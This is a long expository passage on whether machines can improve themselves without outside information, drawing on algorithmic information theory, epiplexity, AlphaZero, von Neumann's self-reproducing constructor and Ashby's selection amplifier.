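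Legg draws a further conclusion that seems to count against self-improving machines. For any level of complexity, there are predictors that learn every sequence up to that level. But above some level, a consistent formal system that can express such claims cannot prove this of any particular predictor. Legg puts that limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. If there were proofs above it, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. That predictor would be much more complex than the program, which is impossible.

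A machine that insisted on this kind of proof before it adopted a successor would reach a point where it could not adopt one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) similarly finds that automated systems that must pass a check before each update cannot, in general, be guaranteed to make reliable progress in an unbounded setting. Designers can recover such guarantees by limiting the proposals and the evaluation. Both results still allow a machine to improve without a guarantee. Legg expected that developing very general predictors would become mainly experimental.

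### The objection from the halting problem

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* answers a version of the objection based on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for all programs, and one that solves it for every program up to a certain size must have a complexity about equal to that size, give or take a constant. According to the objection, a closed machine cannot raise its complexity, so it cannot solve the halting problem for larger and larger programs and must take in outside information to improve.

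Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. Under the theorem, a solver with a given range needs a certain complexity, but it does not follow that a more complex machine has a greater range. A machine that takes in "a bucket of random bits" becomes more complex but no better at mathematics.

Yudkowsky also doubts that opening the machine to the world would help with this problem. If a light in the sky flashed the correct answer for any program, the machine could not tell from the flashes that the answers were true, so its builders would have to make it trust the light. No such light exists in a universe that a computer could simulate. Nor could the machine learn new mathematics from reading a proof in the sky, because with unlimited memory it could have written out every experience it might have, along with its own reactions, without observing the world.

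Yudkowsky goes too far when he says he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. (The number of states measures the size of a Turing machine's table of rules.) Such a machine exists. It contains a smaller machine that halts, but only after more steps than any 50-state machine that halts. The larger machine uses the smaller one as a clock and classifies any machine still running when the clock stops as one that will never halt. Nobody has a way to recognise the right clock, by reasoning or by observation.

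The same is true of Legg's construction of a predictor that can learn everything up to n bits. The predictor needs only about n + 2 log₂ n bits, and nearly all of them encode the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. The extra complexity that the theorem requires is therefore the answer to a mathematical question, rather than knowledge of the world. No general method can settle that question, and observing the world would hardly help a machine answer it.

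### The 400-bit civilisation

Yudkowsky's own argument against premise 3 is a thought experiment. Someone writes a 400-bit program and runs it on a computer with unlimited memory. The program simulates a universe in which life evolves, and some of it becomes intelligent, builds computers and spreads between galaxies. After an immense time, the program sends a message across this universe containing a problem, instructions for answering, and a threat to destroy everything if the answer is wrong.

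This simulated civilisation and everything it has ever learned have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 400 bits. A single human brain is far more complex by that measure, but few people would expect the brain to solve the problem first. Yudkowsky traces the civilisation's mathematical skill back to what its members learned, then to the first minds, which natural selection produced by keeping what worked, and finally to the simulated laws of physics, with nothing added from outside at any stage.

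One could object that the skill was in the 400 bits all along. Yudkowsky replies that by this reasoning, Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist". The civilisation can answer people's questions, which the program cannot do at its first step.

Nobody has written such a program or knows whether 400 bits would be enough. The essay assumes that the laws of physics are short and that the universe needs no long list of starting conditions. Tiny programs can set off a vast amount of computation. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) describes a 49-bit program that outputs a number larger than Graham's number, which is itself far too large to write out in digits. But this example doesn't show that short programs can give rise to minds or civilisations.

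Even if the program needed four billion bits, the civilisation would be hardly more complex than the lifeless gas it came from, since describing either one takes only the program and the number of steps to run it. Premise 3 would still fail, because capability would have grown enormously while complexity had hardly grown.

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters much more. People could not build a computer that simulates a whole universe for billions of years, and Yudkowsky concedes that a closed mind running on a laptop might be far more limited in practice. The thought experiment is a good reason to reject premise 3 as a general principle, but it doesn't show how much a closed machine could achieve with realistic computing power.

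Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a mind can work out even with unlimited computing, and he describes it with the busy beaver function. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n) could solve the halting problem for all n-state machines started this way by running each of them for BB(n) steps. Yudkowsky thinks that a closed mind should not be able to find BB(100), and guesses that even an endlessly growing human civilisation might never agree on the value of BB(n) for n beyond 15 or 20.

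People are nowhere near that. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the sixth value as unsolved. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that BB(6) has so many digits that carving one into every atom in the universe would barely make a start. In October 2026 the Russian-language report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) described a system based on Google's Gemini that had proved new rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines. It is still unknown whether those machines ever halt. Tromp's encoding of a six-state machine takes 60 bits, and human civilisation has vastly more information than that, so a lack of information is not what holds it back.

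### What a machine has to be told

The gigabyte of random data that repeats forever shows where premise 3 is right and where it is wrong. During the first gigabyte, every predictor, however intelligent, gets about half the bits wrong, which is about 4 billion mistakes. When the data start again, a predictor that checks for repetition may make a few dozen more mistakes and then no others, whereas one that never checks keeps getting half the bits wrong forever. The first 4 billion mistakes are unavoidable because the data are contingent facts, which could have been otherwise. Avoiding the later mistakes takes only skill at inference, which a short program can provide.

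A machine has to receive contingent facts from somewhere. It cannot work out how a hidden coin landed, and neither can any successor it designs, because the data-processing inequality applies to the whole chain. The same is true of a new alloy's melting point if the machine does not know enough physics to calculate it. Yudkowsky similarly says that looking at the stars helps one find out where in the universe one is, but is not a good way to learn mathematics that one could have worked out in a simulation. If a better design depends on contingent facts that the machine lacks, premise 3 is true of that design, and a closed machine could find it only by luck.

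A machine can have all the facts it needs and still fail to infer what follows from them. A successor that infers more from the same facts, or does so sooner, is more capable without having been given any new facts.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Every learner starts out favouring some hypotheses, and a bias that suits our world partly reflects information about it. In Solomonoff's scheme, this bias depends on the choice of universal computer. For any string, however complex, someone could design a computer on which a one-bit program prints it, and a predictor based on that computer would give that string a high probability from the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* therefore calls for a "natural" computer without such built-in biases, but acknowledges that nobody has rigorously defined one. A poor choice of computer does only limited damage, because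 it changes complexities by at most a constant, which limits how much extra evidence the learner needs.

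## What computation adds to a short description

The product of two prime numbers determines both primes, so it leaves no Shannon uncertainty about them. A short program can find them by trying every possible divisor, but if the product has 300 digits, the program may need around 10¹⁵⁰ divisions. That is far more than any computer could carry out, and a person who has only the product cannot use the primes.

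Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not register this difference either. Logical depth and epiplexity do take running time into account.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines logical depth as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. The definition uses a universal computer that receives coin flips as its program, like the one behind Solomonoff's predictor. Let P(x) be the probability that this computer prints x and halts, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

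Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

If t is a trillion and b is 20, a string counts as deep when programs that finish within a trillion steps contribute less than a millionth of its total probability. The chance that one of them produced the string is lower than the chance of a fair coin landing tails twenty times in a row.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A record of a million coin flips is also shallow, because a program that contains the whole record is about as short as any that prints it, and it runs quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the only known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved that a short, fast one doesn't exist. Bennett counts a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution, but an old rock is not deep if a computer could quickly simulate its ageing.

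Under what Bennett calls the slow growth law for logical depth, a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, but a slow process can do so without any outside information. If "information" in premise 1 of the objection meant logical depth, the premise would be false, because a machine can make something deeper than itself by computing for long enough. The result can then be copied quickly. For example, a single bacterium in a bottle of nutrient solution soon multiplies to fill it, and Bennett remarks that the full bottle seems only slightly more complex than the single cell.

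A deep object need not be useful, since a long, pointless calculation may produce one. Depth is also very hard to measure. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson describes an attempt to measure the patterns that form while cream mixes into coffee. The team rejected logical depth because they knew no practical way to estimate it, even crudely.

### Epiplexity

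*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Researchers can estimate it by training neural networks.

Take some data X and a limit T on running time. Consider all the programs that can assign a probability to any possible version of the data within that time, and let P* be the one that minimises

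|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For P*, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much time.

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just treats all strings as equally likely. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time finds nearly all of its information random and almost none of it structural. A deterministic program can therefore greatly increase the information such an observer faces,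 though in this case the added information is useless.

The proofs about structure are much weaker. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is slow. Finzi and colleagues think a program's length probably sets no general limit on the epiplexity of its output, but they have not proved this. The case that computation can create a lot of structure therefore depends on their experiments.

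Epiplexity is estimated by training a neural network on the data and tracking its prediction error. If the error keeps falling for a long time, the network is absorbing a lot of structure. The quick version of this method typically gives figures several times higher than a more rigorous one, so comparisons between data sets are more meaningful than the absolute numbers.

One experiment uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps from a starting row of 64 cells, with 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules. Under rule 15, the network soon learned everything there was to learn, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30, the network made no progress, so the data had the maximum entropy and no epiplexity.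 Under rule 54, the error fell slowly throughout, a sign of high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much that the network could learn.

In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table giving the probability that each of eight symbols follows any given symbol. The network received the table with some columns missing. To predict well, it had to use the columns it was given and infer the missing ones from the sequence, and it learned to do both. Epiplexity was higher with a partly hidden table than with a complete table or none. The program that generated the data did no inference, so the network had learned a skill that was not in that program.

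The amount of structure, measured as epiplexity, also depends on the observer's computing power. With a moderate budget, the best networks for rule 54 predicted the final row directly, probably by learning which kinds of moving patterns occur and how they collide. Epiplexity rose with the budget at first. Beyond a certain point, it dropped sharply because the best network worked through the steps one by one, which requires little more than the short rule.

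Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on recorded chess games in two formats, with the final position given either after the moves or before them. The order doesn't change the Shannon information, but putting the position first made the data harder to predict and increased its epiplexity. After further training, the two networks solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one that had seen the position first was better at judging which player had the better position. In a comparison of English text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters, text had the most epiplexity and images had the least. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random.

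Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, whether or not that structure is useful, so functional information is still the better measure of whether a design works.

### AlphaZero

One puzzle that Finzi and colleagues wanted to explain was AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind gave the program the rules of each game, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. DeepMind also gave it a neural network suited to boards, a way of writing positions and moves as grids of numbers, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. Most other settings came from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program. AlphaZero had no human games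 to study and no advice on what makes a position good, and its network started with random parameters.

For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. Each one followed a line of play into the future, favouring moves that it had seldom tried, that the network thought probable or that had led to high values so far. AlphaZero then picked a move at random, with the most-tried moves the most likely. When the game ended, the rules gave the result z, which was −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or 1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to minimise

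(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the result well. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p are close to π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, because it looks ahead and sometimes reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result. Training the network to imitate the search lets the network find in one step what used to take hundreds of simulations. The next search starts from this improved network and finds even better moves.

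The table shows AlphaZero's 2017 training and its results in the 100-game matches that followed, played at one minute per move. Stockfish was the champion chess program, and Elmo was the champion shogi program.

| Game | Games of self-play | Hours of training | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
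| Go | 21 million | 34 | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between them, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine. It had also discovered the common human openings on its own.

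AlphaZero could not have learned chess by memorising positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷. Even if every training game had lasted 500 moves, AlphaZero would have simulated fewer than 2 × 10¹³ positions.

Its strength did not come from random numbers either, although it used them to vary its play. According to the 2018 paper, all the independent training runs reached similar performance, though the random numbers may have affected which strong network each run produced.

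If the random numbers come from a formula, a description of AlphaZero's trained network needs only the training program, the rules and the number of steps. The network takes up megabytes, but its Kolmogorov complexity is much lower. However, its functional information for playing chess rose enormously during training, because parameter settings that can beat Stockfish are far rarer than settings that produce beginner-level play. So if information means functional information, AlphaZero is a counterexample to premise 1. Its training was not recursive self-improvement, though, because the learning method stayed the same throughout.

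One reply to Troynikov, apparently by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, uses AlphaZero to show what Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. AlphaZero after one game of self-play and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have nearly the same complexity, because their source code differs only in the few characters that give the number of games. But only the second can play Go well without further training. At AlphaZero's 2017 pace, 10²⁰ games of Go would take about 18 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

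### The cost of blind search

The simplest way for a computer to gain functional information is to try designs at random and keep the best. If a design has I bits of functional information, a fraction 2⁻ᴵ of all possible designs do at least as well, so finding one that good takes 2ᴵ trials on average. N trials therefore yield about log₂ N bits. The chance of beating log₂ N by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten bits.

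Forty bits therefore take about 1.1 trillion trials, and each additional bit doubles that number. At a billion trials per second, 40 bits take 18 minutes, 60 bits take 37 years and 80 bits take 38 million years. Random typing would take about 140 billion attempts to produce the ten-letter fire message, which contains 37 bits.

Finzi and colleagues observed a similar need for computation when they hid the first h bits of a 32-bit row and trained a network to predict the row that results from four steps of rule 30. The computation required for training grew exponentially with h, as expected if the network had to check all 2ʰ possible values of the hidden bits.

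Yampolskiy discusses brute-force self-improvement, in which a machine goes through every possible program up to some length and adopts one that it can prove to be better. This is certain to succeed if such a program and proof exist, but there are too many candidates to search in practice.

AlphaZero adjusted one network repeatedly, so each game built on what it had learned from earlier ones. Natural selection also builds on partial successes. If AlphaZero had instead drawn 44 million networks at random and kept the best one, it would have gained about 25 bits of design information and would probably still have played terribly. How much design information a computer gains from a given amount of work therefore depends heavily on how it searches.

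### Whether the builder is already as smart

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction that no program can improve itself on purpose. Suppose a program R cannot solve a problem X, but rewrites itself and then solves it. R did the rewriting, so the rewriting can count as part of R's way of solving X. Then R could already solve X, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can build a smarter agent must already be as capable as the new one. Mahoney has made the same claim.

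The proof depends on what "cannot solve" means. If it means that R will never solve X, however long it runs and however it rewrites itself, the proof is valid but excludes very little, because it doesn't apply to a program that will one day rewrite itself and solve X. If it means that R, as it is now, cannot solve X within an hour, there is no contradiction, because R may spend a week writing a successor that solves X in a minute.

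The abilities a system could eventually gain are not abilities it already has. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess through training, but it was not superhuman before its first game, when its network was random.

The difference matters even more when there are many problems to solve. If R had to write the successor from scratch for each of a thousand problems like X, it would take about 19 years. If R keeps the successor, it needs one week to write it and about 17 hours to solve all the problems.

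Mahoney's own formal model avoids the confusion because a program counts as an improvement if it scores higher at some time limit.

The argument shows that the successors of a closed deterministic machine can never find an answer that the machine would not have led to. But an intelligence explosion is about how soon machines reach a given level of ability, which depends on what a machine can do within a given time.

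### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of work had sped it up only slightly, without lowering the exponent. Computer scientists therefore adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower it, and used this to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The same method finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in about n^2.9995 steps, where the old exponent was 3.

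Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm. An employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month.

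The algorithm builds on Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying long, thin matrices, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Coppersmith's method applies the identity repeatedly, so the calculation branches like a tree, with multiplications at the tips. The new algorithm needs only some entries of the final matrix, so it skips every branch that contributes to none of them. Each entry needs one multiplication of its own but shares the rest with many other entries, which keeps the total low. Researchers had already translated 3SUM into a problem of this kind to argue that the second problem was hard, and the same translation now makes 3SUM easier to solve.

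All of this followed from the axioms of mathematics long before anyone knew it. A short program could go through all possible proofs, in order of length, until it found a proof that some algorithm solves 3SUM in fewer than n^1.9999 steps. The algorithm it would find has low Kolmogorov complexity, and this was already true in 1982. But this search is blind, and nobody could have waited for it to finish.

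Claude's algorithm was new as measured by functional information, because programs that solve 3SUM this fast are rarer than programs that solve it in n² steps. The improvement has no practical use so far. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constant factors enormous, and even ignoring them, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new method to halve the number of steps.

Claude had presumably read the work of Schönhage and Coppersmith in training, so a defender of the information objection could reply that Claude's initial specification already contained the information. This is true in the sense that the product of two primes contains the primes, which still have to be computed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also knew that work, and had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities without success.

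## How a machine can build a more complicated machine

Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited posthumously by Arthur Burks, includes a December 1949 lecture that presents two conflicting conclusions about machines that build other machines. The first is that each generation should be simpler than the one before, because a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as rules for doing the work. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. The second is that complexity can be maintained or even increase, because living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complicated than their ancestors. Von Neumann remarked that one can adopt either view within a minute, and that each seems obvious at the time.

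Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things", not how intricate an object is. This is closer to functional information than to Kolmogorov complexity. He admitted that he could neither define nor measure it, but thought his conclusion would probably hold even if one just counted parts.

### A constructor and its tape

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks reconstructed the list of parts from notes and memories of lectures given in June 1948. Of the eight kinds, four produce, pass on or block signals. The others are a rigid girder, a device that welds parts together, a device that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts. Von Neumann thought that choosing the parts took common sense. If they were whole organisms, there would be nothing left to explain, and if they were atoms, the problem would become one of chemistry.

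The machine gets its instructions from a tape, which is a chain of girders. A joint with a side piece stands for 1, and a joint with no side piece stands for 0. Let X be any machine, and let φ(X) be the tape that describes how to build it. A plus sign means that things are joined together, and an arrow means "produces".

The first device is a general constructor, A. It reads a tape, using it up in the process, and builds whatever the tape describes:

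A + φ(X) → X

The second is a copier, B, which turns one tape into two without interpreting it:

B + φ(X) → φ(X) + φ(X)

The third is a controller, C. It switches on B and then A, ties the finished machine to the remaining copy of the tape, and cuts both loose:

(A + B + C) + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

So far, no machine has produced anything more complicated than what it received, because the description of X is as complicated as X. But X can be any machine, including A + B + C itself:

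(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The machine has now built a copy of itself, complete with a tape. The parent has no tape left, but Burks points out that it would keep one if B made three copies instead of two.

The design uses the tape in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. The tape therefore has to describe only the body of the machine. If it also had to describe itself, that description would have to include another description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in both ways too, but nobody knew its structure until 1953.

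A machine could also try to reproduce by inspecting its own parts. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* collects von Neumann's reasons for preferring a tape that holds the machine's description. A tape stays the same while it is read, unlike a working machine, which moves and reacts when examined. Reading along a line is also easier than recording how parts fit together in three dimensions. Most importantly, a copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length, so the descriptions can grow without changing the copier.

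### Where the extra complexity comes from

Let R stand for the whole reproducing machine, A + B + C, and suppose the tape also describes some further device D, which can be anything at all:

R + φ(R + D) → (R + D) + φ(R + D)

The offspring has a working device that its parent lacked, so it is more complicated, whether measured by its number of parts or by what it can do. A can build such an offspring because it takes its plans from a tape. A factory for one model of car seems unable to do the same because its plans are built into its tools.

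The offspring's Kolmogorov complexity hardly differs from the parent's, however, because the parent's tape already contained the description of D. Growth also stops after one generation, since the offspring has the same tape as its parent and so builds only copies of itself.

Further growth requires a change to the tape. Von Neumann considered what happens if a single element changes at random. If the change is in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. If it is in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the next generation will usually be sterile. But if it is in the description of D, the offspring has a modified device D′ and a tape that describes D′, so it passes the modification on. He expected most random changes to be fatal, but some lineages can survive a change because the tape describes the machinery for reproduction separately from everything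 else.

None of this contradicts the theorem that a program's output can be only slightly more complex than the program and its input together. The random change comes from outside the machine, so it counts as input.

Suppose the tape has a million symbols and one of them flips in each generation. Specifying which one takes about 20 bits. After 1,000 generations, with flips in 1,000 different places, the tape can be up to about 11,400 bits more complex than it was at the start. (This is less than 20,000 because the order of the flips doesn't affect the final tape.) In a closed deterministic lineage, by contrast, the machine of the thousandth generation can be only about 17 bits more complex than the first, plus a constant.

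D′ can have these extra bits without being any better than D. A lineage that kept every nonfatal change would fill its tapes with useless information.

### The critical size

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above this level construction can become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each machine producing others that are more complex and can do more. A year later, Turing similarly asked whether a machine's ideas could multiply like neutrons in a supercritical pile.

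Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate and that the figure would depend on how one defined the parts. He later designed a self-reproducing machine for a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. In Avida, the software world of self-copying programs, a program needs only 15 instructions to reproduce.

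These figures differ so much because some environments handle more of a machine's reproduction than others. Taylor explains this for Tierra, a forerunner of Avida, in which the operating system plays the roles of A and C, and only B and D are written into each program. So the number of parts, or of bits, that a machine needs before it can have more complicated descendants depends on both the machine and its environment.

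*Von Neumann Redux* (McMullin and Hasegawa, 2011) says von Neumann's real achievement was to show how a machine can, directly or indirectly, give rise to machines arbitrarily more complex than itself, with self-reproduction as a special case. In his design, a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a controller (C) can carry an additional device (D). One can turn the description of any D into the description of any other by changing, adding or removing one symbol at a time, while A, B and C stay the same. A path therefore leads from machines with a trivial D to machines with a D of any complexity, and every machine along it can reproduce as long as the half-finished devices don't interfere with reproduction.

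Even if this path exists, a lineage may not take it. McMullin and Hasegawa wrote an Avida program on von Neumann's plan, with a coded description of itself and a table for translating the code into instructions. The lineage soon produced programs that copied themselves directly and had neither a description nor a table. The researchers had expected natural selection to preserve the table or slowly modify it, and they were surprised that a single mutation was enough to cause the change. The new programs took over because they didn't spend time on translation, and McMullin and Hasegawa saw no realistic way for the lineage to return to von Neumann's plan.

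These experiments were preliminary and took place in a world designed to make direct copying easy. The simpler programs could still mutate and evolve, but they had quickly lost the general constructor because it gave them no advantage in that environment.

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli had met a similar problem in some of the earliest experiments on artificial evolution. He worked out his first simulations by hand on graph paper. Whole numbers copied themselves along a row of squares, and a new number appeared wherever two copies collided. The numbers mutated and competed, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Clusters of numbers that depended on each other to reproduce appeared, and in 1953 he began studying them on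 the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton.

### The quarrel over the chess machine

A random change to a tape is useful only if something distinguishes good changes from bad ones. This point came up in March 1952 at a Macy Conference in New York on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a chess machine could outplay its designer. He proposed a machine that would make random moves, keeping those that led to wins and dropping those that led to losses.

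Julian Bigelow, the engineer in charge of building von Neumann's computer, objected that randomness adds no information. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that a systematic search would do just as well.

Bigelow was right about the random moves. Coin tosses carry no Shannon information about chess, and by the data-processing inequality, processing them can't produce any. But Ashby's machine would also receive the results of its games. Suppose it has 1,024 ways of playing, exactly one of them beats a certain opponent, and nobody knows which. If the machine tries them until it wins, it gains 10 bits of information about which one works. All 10 bits come from the wins and losses, and the random source only determines the order of the trials.

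Wiesner was right too, and in this example a systematic search is even better. A machine that goes down a list needs about 512 trials on average, whereas one that picks at random and may repeat itself needs about 1,024. Random order can still help when all the good candidates are near the end of the list. But neither method could try every possible way of playing chess, so a practical machine has to build on partial successes, as AlphaZero did.

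Neither objection refutes Ashby's main point. The designer has to supply a source of candidates and a way to recognise a win, and neither requires much skill at chess. Premise 2 of the information objection is false when the results come from games against an outside opponent, because those games give the machine new input. A closed machine playing against itself receives no new input.

Ashby's *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* appeared in May 1952. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of his papers, connects it to the argument from design, which infers a divine designer from the claim that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby replied that a machine can show more design than its builder put into it if it learns from its own experience. Its true designer is then, in his view, the builder together with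 the environment the machine gets information from. One could accept this and still say that no design comes from nothing, but the builder would no longer limit how much design the machine can show.

Barricelli tried something close to Ashby's proposal in 1959 and 1960. Whenever two of his number organisms tried to occupy the same square, they played a simple game called Tac Tix, and the winner took the square. A stretch of 16 numbers in each organism determined its strategy. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the share of organisms that played with some skill rose in several runs. The improvement was inconsistent, and in at least one run it stopped when a parasite evolved. The rules for turning numbers into strategies were fixed, so the organisms could become better players but could not change how their strategies were encoded.

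### Ashby's selection amplifier

In his 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in the same collection, Ashby argued that finding an answer always amounts to selecting it. Producing candidates is easy. A doodling child might write the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50, the equation is one of about 2⁷³ possible strings. Ashby calculated that if one recorded a 0 or a 1 each time a molecule in a cubic centimetre of air turned left or right, the digits would contain the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they would also contain every false equation of the same length, and picking out the true one would take about 73 bits of information from another source. Ashby wrote that as the child learns mathematics, it becomes less productive and more selective.

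Ashby then answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. A medieval engineer could have argued in the same way that no machine can do more work than its operator puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running. Energy is conserved throughout, but most of it comes from the coal, not the stoker. Ashby wanted designers to use a small amount of selection to set off a much larger amount.

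He gave the example of someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, which is a selection of 1 bit. The caller's secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. One bit has led to 15.6 only because the directory, which plays the part of the coal, already connected names with numbers. The example therefore shows how someone can use stored information, not how to create it.

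Ashby's own machine relied on trial and error instead of a directory. He connected a tester to the system he wanted to change. The tester disturbs the system at random until the system passes the test. The designer does not need to know beforehand of any state that will pass.

Ashby had built a machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It had four interacting boxes of components, each with a needle. Whenever the needles did not settle in the middle, the machine changed the settings in the boxes, using about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers. Selecting one of these combinations takes about 18 bits, or fewer if many of them work. Ashby anticipated the objection that the designer had supplied the table, and answered that a noisy vacuum tube could replace it. Wiesner's argument also applies here, since a list of all the settings would also have worked.

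The paper's most ambitious example is an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Writing down these conditions is much easier than finding an arrangement that meets them. But the tester stops at the first arrangement that passes, however bad it is in ways the designer forgot to mention.

Ashby knew that the search might take too long. He assumed that each side in chess has ten pieces with six moves each, and estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would take nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side. His estimate is far too high because he multiplied as if all ten pieces moved at every turn. A player moves only one piece, so there are about 60 options per turn and 13 million sequences of four turns, which the machine could check in 13 seconds.

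Ashby's main reason for hope still holds despite this mistake. Suppose a design has 1,000 components with 100 options each. Testing every combination at one per second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years, and a machine a trillion times faster would still need about 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. If one can test each component separately, there are only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day. Most real problems lie between these extremes. Ashby also suggested searching in a model of the world instead of the world itself, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they found Neptune by calculation. A search must take at least as long as writing down the answer, but that time grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

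So selection can be amplified. A designer who can test candidates may obtain a design that he could never have written, though he must run trials to find it.

### An introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a modern counterpart to von Neumann's critical size. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the ability to simulate its own operation and use that simulation to direct changes to itself. They call this ability introspection, and they find no evidence that current language models have it in full.

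Their formal model uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. It implies that one can write a program as if it had its own source code at hand, without any infinite regress. The trick is the same as with von Neumann's tape, because the program stores a description that it uses both as instructions and as data. In the model, a program with the code e produces its successor e′ in three steps:

e′ = M(V(f(e)))

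Here f simulates the program for a limited number of steps, V evaluates the record of the simulation, and M uses the verdict to write new code.

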